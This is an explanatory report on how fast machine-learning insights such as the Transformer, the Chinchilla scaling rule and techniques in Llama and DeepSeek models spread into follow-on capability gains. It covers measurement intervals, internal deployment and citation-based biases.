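# How quickly machine learning breakthroughs spread into follow-on capability gains

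## What counts as a breakthrough, a follow-on gain and a lag

In machine learning, programs learn a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Progress depends heavily on reuse. One team publishes a better way to build or train a system, and other teams copy and alter the method to build stronger systems. How long this takes matters for policy as well as research, because safety researchers and governments have from the first sign of a new capability until its wide availability to prepare. Estimates range from a few months to more than five years, partly because people measure different intervals.

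In this report, an *insight* is a technical idea that later systems build on: an architecture (the plan of a neural network), a training method, a dataset, or a rule for how performance grows with size. People call an insight a "breakthrough" when it turns out to matter a great deal, which they can usually judge only afterwards. A *follow-on gain* is a measured rise in what AI systems can do that depends on an earlier insight. *Diffusion* is the spread of an insight, or of the capability it gives, from its originators to other developers. A *lag* is the time between two dated events, both of which must be named.

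Diffusion here means the spread of know-how among developers, which determines how soon other organisations can build the same thing. It is separate from the adoption of AI by firms and households. A laboratory that rebuilds a transcription tool's underlying model from a published paper contributes to diffusion even if it never sells anything, whereas a hospital that buys the tool contributes only to adoption. Adoption depends on prices, regulation and working habits, and can trail the technology by years.

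Most insights first appear as *preprints*, papers posted online before or without peer review, so the lag usually starts at the preprint's date. Developers compare systems on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, and an *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Replication* means an independent team rebuilds a result, with or without the original code. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It gives a follower some of the leader's capability without showing how the leader achieved it, so a capability can spread before the insight that produced it.

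### Four intervals

The interval from idea to first strong demonstration begins when someone describes an idea and ends when a system using it beats the established methods. It can last decades if the system needs faster chips or more data than are available, or be zero if one preprint introduces the idea and reports that result.

The lag from demonstration to first replication is the time the fastest team takes to reproduce the result, even if many other teams are still struggling to do so. The lag from replication to standard use depends on the rest of the field, so its end date needs a threshold, such as when half of the teams working on a problem use the method by default.

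The *frontier* is the most capable systems at a given date. The interval from frontier capability to cheap or open availability starts when a frontier system reaches a given level of performance, regardless of the ideas behind it, and ends when an open-weight or much cheaper model performs as well. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis describes the gap as cyclical, with a leading laboratory jumping ahead through a new kind of training and the others closing in as they work out what it did. A measurement just after a jump will therefore show a wider gap than one taken a year later.

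### One architecture, six months or five years

The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, shows how much the measured lag depends on which events are chosen. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), written mostly at Google, introduced it in June 2017. Most translation networks at the time were recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence one position at a time, with each step depending on the one before. The Transformer relies on attention, which lets each position draw directly on every other, with weights that the network learns to compute. It can therefore process all positions at once during training, which suits parallel hardware. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. On an English–German test, it scored 28.4 in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was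 more than two points above the previous best.

If the insight is "attention alone", the idea and a strong demonstration of it came in the same preprint, "Attention Is All You Need", and the interval between them was zero. But attention itself was older. Vaswani and colleagues cite a 2014 preprint by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who added it to a recurrent network, and they note that a few earlier systems had already used it without recurrence. Counting attention itself as the insight gives an interval of about three years from the 2014 preprint to the Transformer.

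*Sockeye* (Hieber, Domhan and colleagues, 2017) presented Amazon's translation toolkit in December 2017, six months after the Transformer paper. The toolkit's implementation of the Transformer beat every other model tested, from any toolkit, on two language pairs. The evaluation used newer test data and was not an attempt to reproduce the original score of 28.4, so this replicates the method more than the number. Six months is only an upper limit on the time to the first replication, because another team may have managed it sooner without publishing.

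By the following spring the architecture was standard in translation. Submissions to the annual contest of the Conference on Machine Translation closed on 21 May 2018, eleven months after the preprint (WMT, 2018). Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) counted 29 systems based on the Transformer in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*. Four used the older recurrent design with attention, three used statistical phrase tables and two used hand-written rules. Many teams used a Transformer from an existing toolkit instead of writing their own. RWTH Aachen and the Latvian company Tilde, for example, used Sockeye. Adoption was also less uniform than the count suggests, since the University of Edinburgh mixed Transformers with recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish and used only recurrent networks for its remaining languages. Eleven months is probably near the fast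 end for standard use in any field, because Vaswani and colleagues had designed and tuned the architecture for translation.

The next follow-on gains came outside translation. In 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues), from OpenAI, described a Transformer that was trained to predict the next word in several thousand books and then adjusted to particular tasks. The model set new records on nine of twelve tasks. That October, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported records on eleven tasks with a Google model that learned by filling in masked words, using the text on both sides of each gap. One version, built to the same size as OpenAI's model, averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 75.1 for OpenAI's. This comparison mixes the effect of the training method with that of more data, because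 BERT also trained on English Wikipedia and so saw about four times as much text.

A year later, BERT reached the public. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* announced its use for about one in ten US searches in English. Abril (2019) dates the change to 25 October 2019 in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022, the date of Sam Altman's announcement in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

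| From | To | Lag | What it times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer preprint, June 2017 | Sockeye, December 2017 | 6 months | A replication |
| Transformer preprint, June 2017 | WMT deadline, May 2018 | 11 months | Standard use in one field |
| Transformer preprint, June 2017 | BERT preprint, October 2018 | 16 months | A follow-on gain |
| BERT preprint, October 2018 | BERT in Google Search, October 2019 | 12 months | A product from the originating company |
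| Transformer preprint, June 2017 | GPT-3 preprint, May 2020 | 35 months | A follow-on gain that needed far more compute |
| Transformer preprint, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 months | A mass-market product |

The longer lags include more than the time the Transformer took to spread. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3, roughly 14,000 times as much. Most of the 35 months before GPT-3 passed after other laboratories had understood the architecture, while developers gathered the money, chips and confidence to train at that scale. ChatGPT also needed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI (2022) credits in its launch post. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.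 Calling the 65 months before ChatGPT "the lag of the Transformer" would therefore attribute to one idea the time that several others took. The launches of BERT in Search and of ChatGPT are also events in economic adoption, and neither date shows when a new developer learned to build something.

### The S-shaped curve

The number of teams using a successful idea usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few teams try it first, then many join within a short time, and the rest adopt it slowly. In the simplest model, the logistic curve, if K teams could use the idea and N already do, then r × N × (1 − N/K) teams join per year, where r sets the overall speed. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from and little ready-made code, and it slows again near the end because few teams are left to join. Adoption is fastest when N is half of K.

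If 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 out of 100 teams use a method at the end of five successive years, the new users in each year number 5, 15, 30, 30 and 15. The yearly figure rises and then falls, even though the total keeps rising. An analyst who looks only at the yearly figures might conclude in the fifth year that the method is falling out of use, when 95 of the 100 teams use it.

Citations to a paper can behave in a similar way, and researchers also stop citing what everybody knows. Devlin and colleagues were already leaving out a full description of the Transformer because its use had "become common". If the number of teams in the field doubles, the number of users can double with no change in the share, so shares are a safer measure of speed than counts.

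### Three biases

Right-censoring arises because slow cases from recent years have not finished yet. Suppose researchers publish ten useful ideas every year, of which five always become standard after one year and five after five years. The true average lag is always three years. An analyst who averages the completed cases at the end of 2026 gets three years for ideas from 2015 but one year for ideas from 2024, because the five slow ideas from 2024 have not yet become standard. Diffusion therefore seems to have become three times as fast. Using a fixed window avoids this error, since the share of ideas that became standard within two years is one half for both 2015 and 2024.

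Studying only successful ideas distorts the record, even when every idea has had time to succeed or fail. Suppose twenty ideas look equally promising on publication, four become standard after two years, and sixteen never do. A historian who works backward from today's best systems will find the four and report a lag of two years. Someone reading a new preprint would find it more useful to know that its idea has a one-in-five chance of becoming standard at all. Similarly, a history of the Transformer alone would omit a promising rival that did not become standard, a translation network published by Jonas Gehring and colleagues in 2017. It also did away with recurrence, using convolutions, which combine neighbouring words in a sliding window. Hieber and colleagues built it into Sockeye beside the Transformer and said that both had improved the state of the art. At the 2018 contest, it was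 one component of the University of Cambridge's combined entry, while 29 systems used the Transformer.

The hidden frontier is the work that laboratories have finished but not yet made public. Suppose laboratory A has a capability in January and releases it in July, and laboratory B releases an equal system in October. The public lag is three months. If B released its system as soon as it worked, the true gap was nine months. If B also held its system back for six months, the true gap was three months. In general, the true gap equals the public lag plus A's holding time minus B's, so the public lag can be too short or too long, and it is accurate when both laboratories wait equally long. If B could begin copying only after A's release, the public lag still correctly measures how long the copying took.

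Labs can hold results long enough before publishing to change conclusions about the lag. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier puts the time from GPT-3's publication to a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, at seven months. He uses the date in Gopher's documentation, December 2020. DeepMind didn't publish the paper until December 2021, so using publication dates for both models would give nineteen months. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, which would have lengthened the gap.

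Companies have continued to use new models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and lists three later models that company staff apparently used before the public could: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that major models normally go through months of internal testing and refinement, and that a company may gain more from keeping a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers than from selling competitors access to it. The models that matter for measuring lags are those that outsiders cannot use at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls these "unreleased models", to distinguish them from models that a laboratory both uses internally and sells,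 and warns that their capabilities may be especially hard to assess.

The bias may well grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that a laboratory would withhold its strongest model, partly for fear that rivals would distil it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. A follower could then match every model on the market and still trail the withheld one by an unknown amount.

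## Dating ideas backward from the systems that used them

One way to measure how long ideas take to produce new capabilities is to list the ideas used in a finished system and look up when each first appeared. The method needs little more than publication dates, but it finds only ideas that somebody ended up using. Its results also look more exact than they are, because the analyst has to decide which earlier version of each idea counts as its first appearance.

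### Old algorithms and new datasets

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 Edge piece by the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, compares six widely publicised advances by how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each advance.

| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
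| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 0 years |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources, 1 year |
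| Google's GoogLeNet nears human performance at classifying objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| Google DeepMind's program matches humans at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |
| Average | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

Wissner-Gross inferred that datasets may have been the limiting factor. On this view, the key algorithms are often published but go unused until someone assembles the data they need, and building datasets would bring breakthroughs much faster than inventing algorithms.

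The gap between the columns does not depend on any single case, since every algorithm was at least ten years old and every dataset was at most six. Still, six hand-picked successes are weak evidence for a general claim, and some of the dates are open to dispute. For example, Microsoft researchers did not announce human parity in transcribing conversation until 2016, 22 years after the first date in the table.

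Age is also measured differently in the two columns. An algorithm's age is usually counted from a much older idea, because most of these systems used a variant of the original. A dataset's age is counted from the version the team actually used. Watson's documents count as one year old because they were last updated a year earlier, although Wikipedia, their main source, opened in 2001 and was ten years old. GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as 25 years old, although its particular design of convolutional network was new in 2014.

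One would also expect the datasets to be recent if a lack of data were not delaying breakthroughs. DeepMind's program played games from the Arcade Learning Environment, which was released in 2013, so its 2015 result could not have a dataset lag of more than two years. More generally, teams tend to use the newest data they can get. If a better dataset appears every five years and everyone switches to it at once, the average age of the data behind a breakthrough will be two and a half years, close to the figure in the table, even if every breakthrough depends on something other than data.

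Computing power is the obvious candidate for that other factor. If the table also listed the hardware each system used, it would probably be about as new as the datasets. Deep Blue won largely by searching about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips. Data and compute also tend to grow together, because a bigger dataset is useful only to someone with enough compute to train on it, and six pairs of dates cannot separate their effects.

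Wissner-Gross also suggested in the essay that existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to complete standardised examinations within a few years, given the right datasets. Language models later passed such examinations, but they used the Transformer architecture, which was introduced in 2017, and trained with far more compute than anyone was using in 2016.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment that varied data and methods separately. They took one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut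 it by a factor of 3.7. Data therefore contributed more, as Millidge (2025) had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*.

The same experiment gives little support to the idea that algorithms go unused for lack of data. If they did, a new recipe should help much more with new data than with old. Patel and Han found that the gains from recipes and data were mostly independent. Adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. This is weak evidence about historic breakthroughs, because the models were tiny, each combination had a single training run and the recipes differed mainly in small refinements. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs workable.

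### Thirty-six ingredients of two model families

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, applied the backward method to modern language models. He catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The catalogue also covers DeepSeek-V2 and the first two Llama models, because each model inherits much from its predecessors.

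While studying how much compute it takes to develop an innovation, Barnett recorded when each idea was published. Comparing those dates with the models' dates gives the lag between an idea's publication and its first use in each model family. The table shows this lag in months for twelve of the ideas. A dash means the catalogue does not list the family as using the idea.

| Innovation | What it does | Published | Lag to first Llama model | Lag to first DeepSeek model (V2 or V3) |
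|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | Gives groups of threads on a graphics chip different jobs | 6 Feb 2014 | – | 131 (V3) |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 31 Aug 2015 | 90 (LLaMA) | 104 (V2) |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 14 Nov 2017 | 63 (LLaMA) | 78 (V2) |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 16 Oct 2019 | 40 (LLaMA) | – |
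| SwiGLU | Replaces a simpler function inside each layer | 12 Feb 2020 | 37 (LLaMA) | – |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes word order as rotations | 3 Feb 2021 | 25 (LLaMA) | 39 (V2) |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | Divides compute between model size and data | 29 Mar 2022 | 11 (LLaMA) | – |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 27 May 2022 | 9 (LLaMA) | – |
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory when the finished model runs | 22 May 2023 | 2 (Llama 2) | – |
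| Higher rotary base frequency | Adapts rotary embeddings to longer texts | 27 Sep 2023 | 7 (Llama 3) | – |
| FP8-LM | Trains with 8-bit numbers | 27 Oct 2023 | – | 14 (V3) |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 30 Apr 2024 | – | 8 (V3) |

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the seven ideas that entered the Llama series with its first model. According to *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), the base value of rotary embeddings stayed at 10,000 through Llama 2 and rose to 500,000 in Llama 3. The end date for that change is therefore April 2024, when the first Llama 3 models came out.

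If each idea counts once, at its earlier use, the lags run from 2 months to almost 11 years, with a median between 19 and 20 months. For the nine Llama lags alone, the median is 25 months.

DeepSeek's median lag depends heavily on whether the company's own innovations are counted. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and he warns that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation. Two of the five, a memory-saving form of attention and DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, first appeared in the report on the model that used them, so their lag is zero. The median lag to V2 or V3 is 28 months across all 17, and 35 months without DeepSeek's own five. Those five give some indication of how quickly one company turned its research into a product, but they don't measure diffusion, which requires an idea to reach somebody else.

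Citations also leave gaps. The catalogue credits RMSNorm to Llama alone, even though DeepSeek (2024) mentions RMSNorm operations in its own report on V3.

A long lag can reflect a developer's late start rather than slow adoption. Meta's first LLaMA paper appeared in February 2023 and DeepSeek began only that year, so neither family could have used byte-pair encoding in 2016. Other developers had often used an idea earlier. Touvron and colleagues name Google's PaLM as their inspiration for using SwiGLU in LLaMA. PaLM appeared in April 2022, 26 months after the SwiGLU preprint and almost eleven months before LLaMA.

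Multi-token prediction is the best example in the table of an idea moving quickly between companies. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published it on 30 April 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 followed on 27 December. In the original version, separate parts of the network predict several future tokens in parallel. DeepSeek instead made the extra predictions in sequence, each building on the one before. Pre-training took a little under two months, so DeepSeek must have settled on the design by early November. That left about six months to read the paper, change the method and test it.

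Grouped-query attention seems to have spread even faster, reaching Llama 2 within two months. But it refines multi-query attention, which dates from 2019, and the lag from that older idea is more than three and a half years. The choice of starting point matters even more for mixture of experts, a technique that sends each token through only a few specialised parts of a network. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to 1991, the same origin that Wissner-Gross used for Watson. The lag to DeepSeek-V2 is 33 years from that date, but four months from DeepSeek's own variant, published in January 2024.

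Even a technique that can be dated accurately may have done little for the model that used it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, in which the developers added or removed the new part while holding model size and data fixed, and 34 had no comparison at all. Türkoğlu also cites a 2021 study in which Sharan Narang and colleagues rebuilt many proposed changes to the Transformer in a shared codebase and found that most brought no improvement.

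Ingredients can also spread through copied code. Türkoğlu found that 39 of the 48 language-model architectures added to Hugging Face's widely used software library in 2025 borrow most or all of their main building blocks from an existing model, usually Llama. Part of this is due to coding style, because the library began around 2024 to write new models as edits of old ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also credits Meta's gains mainly to better data and larger scale, not to changes in architecture. The lags in the table therefore measure the time to first use, and only some of them also measure the time to a follow-on gain.

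### Why the recent lags look short

The table seems to show ideas spreading much faster over time. Those from before 2020 took more than three years to reach either family, while those from 2022 onward took 14 months or less.

Most of this pattern comes from how the lags are calculated. Seven of the nine Llama lags end on the same day, 27 February 2023, so each of the seven is the idea's age on that day. If an idea appeared a month later, its lag is a month shorter. Byte-pair encoding therefore had to have a much longer lag than FlashAttention, which is a more recent idea.

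DeepSeek-V3 imposes a similar limit. It was released in December 2024, so any 2024 idea in the catalogue must have a lag of less than twelve months. Slower ideas from that year are missing because of right-censoring.

Dating ideas backward from an older system is misleading in the same way. The original Transformer of June 2017 used byte-pair encoding, which was then 21 months old, and layer normalisation, which was 11 months old. Somebody listing that model's components would also have concluded that recent ideas spread within a year or two, but measuring back from LLaMA gives a lag of 90 months for byte-pair encoding.

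To detect a real acceleration, an analyst would have to take lists of promising ideas made when the ideas first appeared and compare the shares adopted within a fixed window. Barnett deliberately included only innovations that the developers had used, which suited his question but rules out that comparison.

Diffusion may nonetheless have sped up. Millidge observed in August 2025 that big laboratories had begun to adopt larger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's form of attention, and that a newer optimiser, Muon, was starting to replace AdamW. He contrasted this with 2022 to 2024, when progress came largely from scaling up. This is an informed impression that nobody has yet tested by measurement.

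### Why some ideas wait

Warp specialization has the longest lag in the table, almost eleven years, mostly because the language models of 2014 didn't have the communication problem it later helped solve, not because the idea spread slowly. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose parts sit on many machines, and DeepSeek found that moving data between the machines took about as long as the computation itself. It reserved 20 processing units on each chip for communication and used warp specialization to divide the work of sending, forwarding and receiving data.

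Developers could not rely on training with 8-bit numbers until they had suitable chips and evidence that rounding errors would not spoil a very large model. DeepSeek tested the method at two smaller scales before relying on it. Developers put off other ideas to avoid risking a training run that costs millions of dollars. Meta knew about mixture of experts in 2024 but chose a conventional design for Llama 3 to keep training stable.

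#### The late correction of the scaling rule

Sometimes a capability gain has to wait until someone finds a mistake in earlier work. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or text fragments, in the training data. A developer with more compute must decide how to divide it between a bigger model and more text. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that N should grow as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow as about C^0.5.

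Under the first rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Under the second, both should grow tenfold. DeepMind tested the second rule, its own, by building Chinchilla. The model had a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier Gopher and was trained on much more text. Chinchilla matched or beat Gopher on all five common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues collected scores for both models.

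The correction came 26 months after the mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises later studies, which attribute the mistake to the small size of OpenAI's test models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a warm-up period that stayed the same length for every run. The two rules perform almost equally well within the range that OpenAI tested and diverge only in larger runs.

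*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, gives two likely reasons for the delay. The error made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it required an expensive series of large runs.

The first reason probably explains only part of the wait. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the right rule was worth a factor of 3.7 in compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and that the benefit grows with scale. GPT-3 used about 24 times that much compute in 2020. They caution that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, but if OpenAI followed its own rule, the error was already wasting a lot of compute almost two years before DeepMind published the correction.

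The compute needed to find the Chinchilla result looks more important. Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments used 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute that went into GPT-3 and almost 800 times as much as the experiments for RMSNorm. Very few organisations could have run the Chinchilla experiments, and those that could had no strong reason to doubt the existing rule.

DeepMind's correction spread quickly once published, reaching LLaMA in eleven months. By then Touvron and colleagues had already moved past it, training their smaller models on far more text than the new rule recommends, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a larger one that performs as well. The catalogue records eleven months for the Chinchilla rule because it counts from the correction's publication and leaves out the 26 months before it.

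#### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The Chinchilla rule is one of a group of ideas whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Researchers express this benefit as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement without the technique.

Suppose a model trained with compute C has an error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, of a × C^(−α) with the old method and b × C^(−β) with the new one. The new method matches an old run of size C with a smaller amount of compute, C′, where b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α). Solving for C′ shows that the gain, C/C′, is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). The gain is therefore the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and rises with compute if β is larger than α.

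An idea with α/β = 0.8 could double the compute needed at 10¹⁸ FLOP and still help at larger budgets, because every tenfold increase in the budget multiplies its gain by about 1.6. It would break even at roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and cut the compute needed by a factor of eight at 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject it.

The Transformer's advantage also seems to grow with scale, though it was never worse than what it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017. The Transformer's gain was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves gives a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and several hundredfold at 2023 budgets.

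Gundlach and colleagues combine their estimates into a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM by 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Most of the other improvements they tested gave less than a factor of two each, and their benefit was about the same at every size.

These numbers are extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. The team also acknowledges that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs' scaling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still considers it plausible that a few scale-dependent changes and better data account for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

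Sanderson and colleagues tested other techniques for the same effect, using models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, multi-query attention had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67, and sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52. Both gains were below 1, meaning the techniques were harmful. In the larger model, the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96, respectively.

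Neither technique reached break-even, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which the team had classed as equally useful at every scale, also became less useful in the larger model. The main attraction of multi-query attention was faster text generation rather than more efficient training. It made generation about twelve times faster in the original tests, a benefit that mattered more as models grew and people gave them longer documents.

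Small tests can also overstate how much an idea will help a larger model. Meta found that finishing the training of its 8-billion-parameter model on selected mathematical data improved its results on a set of school mathematics problems by 24%, but the improvement for its 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

This complicates Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations in his catalogue would have been possible even if nobody could spend more compute on experiments than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. His calculation gives every innovation equal weight and covers only the experiments in the original papers. The Transformer's experiments needed 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well under such a cap, but they could not show how valuable the architecture would be in a run thousands of times larger.

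The gap in compute between an idea's first test and a full-scale training run may also be growing. In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop an innovation rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. The two figures come from different samples, but if both are roughly right, the gap across which researchers must extrapolate widens by about 60% a year. Ideas that help only at scale would then become harder to recognise early, even as news of them spreads faster.

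## What citation records show about the speed of uptake

Analysts can use citation databases to check whether ideas spread faster than they used to. The databases cover ordinary papers as well as famous ones, so an analyst isn't limited to studying the ideas that went into a finished system. But researchers cite papers for many reasons, and they may start using an idea long before they publish a paper that cites it.

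### Days to 25 citations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and mid-2024 and calculated their *citation velocity*. For each paper that had reached 25 citations, they divided 25 by the number of days it took to get there. Twenty-five is close to the median citation count for their papers. They preferred this measure to the time until a first citation because other researchers often cite AI papers before the conference has formally published them.

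The average time to 25 citations fell from about 1,150 days to about 700, with the steepest drop between 2010 and 2019. Computer vision was the fastest subfield, averaging about 800 days. In web search and information retrieval, the time fell only from 1,000 to 800 days. Li and colleagues also measured how long the most-cited fifth of papers took to reach 100 citations. Between 2010 and 2019, that time fell from 1,100 to 800 days overall, and from 1,100 to 400 days in computer vision.

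These averages are right-censored, meaning they leave out every paper that has not yet reached the threshold. Suppose that in every year a quarter of papers take 400 days to reach 25 citations and the other quarters take 800, 1,200 and 1,600, so the true average is always 1,000 days. If the data end in December 2024, every paper from 2015 to 2019 has had time to reach 25 citations, and the average for that period is correct. Among papers spread evenly over 2020 to 2024, 78% of the fastest group have reached 25 citations but only 12% of the slowest. The average for the papers that have reached it is therefore about 760 days, which looks like a drop of about a quarter even though the true average is the same.

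A later end date would reduce this censoring bias but not remove it. The bias could therefore explain much of any apparent change after 2020. It explains less of the steeper fall in the 2010s, because even the newest papers from that decade have had about five years to collect citations.

A fixed window also avoids the bias here. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026), a study of biomedical papers, counts only citations received within 12, 18 or 24 months of publication. Its data end on 6 March 2026, so the 24-month count leaves out every paper published after 6 March 2024. For AI conferences, the equivalent would be the share of all papers that reach 25 citations within two years.

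Some of the publication dates are also wrong. Li and colleagues' list of the fastest-spreading machine learning papers gives the date 2017 for two earlier papers. One is the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in deep learning. The other is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. The wrong dates make it look as if each paper collected 25 citations within 20 days. It is unclear how common such errors are, but these two make uptake in the late 2010s look faster.

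The database, OpenAlex, can also make uptake look slower than it was, because it often treats a paper's preprint and conference version as separate works. Li and colleagues found 6,466 citations for "Attention Is All You Need" in OpenAlex, compared with 206,819 in Google Scholar.

### Longer reference lists and earlier preprints

A paper can reach 25 citations sooner without anyone using its idea sooner, because authors now cite more papers. If a paper collects citations at a steady rate, a 64% increase in that rate would cut the time from 1,150 days to 700. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted the references in papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The average list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to about 61 in 2022, before falling to 55 in 2024. These counts cover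 a longer period than Li and colleagues' study, but the increase is so large that longer reference lists alone might explain the whole fall in the time to 25 citations.

NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024. Each new paper can cite older ones, but it also competes with other papers for citations. If output grows at a constant rate and reference lists stay the same length, a typical paper from 2020 collects citations no faster than one from 2010 did. The time to 25 citations falls only if growth speeds up, as it did after 2015 at the conferences that Li and colleagues studied.

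Growth also lowers the average age of the papers researchers cite. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with older work on evaluation metrics. In reward-model papers from 2025, the average cited paper was 3.6 years old and 62% of citations went to work less than two years old. For evaluation metrics, the figures were 5.0 years and 47%.

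Those numbers suggest a fast-moving subfield, but growth in the number of papers could explain much of the difference, even if no one preferred new ideas. Rangarajan and Krishnan say that machine learning output doubles every two to three years. If it doubles every two and a half years, 43% of all papers ever published are less than two years old, and the average paper is 3.6 years old. So someone who picked references at random would also cite mostly recent work.

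Li and colleagues suggest that uptake is fast in computer vision because its standard benchmarks make results quick to reproduce. That is plausible, but some of vision's lead may also reflect how often its researchers cite one another. They did so at about 5.3 times the rate expected from the subfield's size, and this ratio rose from 4.1 to 6.2 over the period. The ratio for the general AI conferences fell from 2.0 to 0.4.

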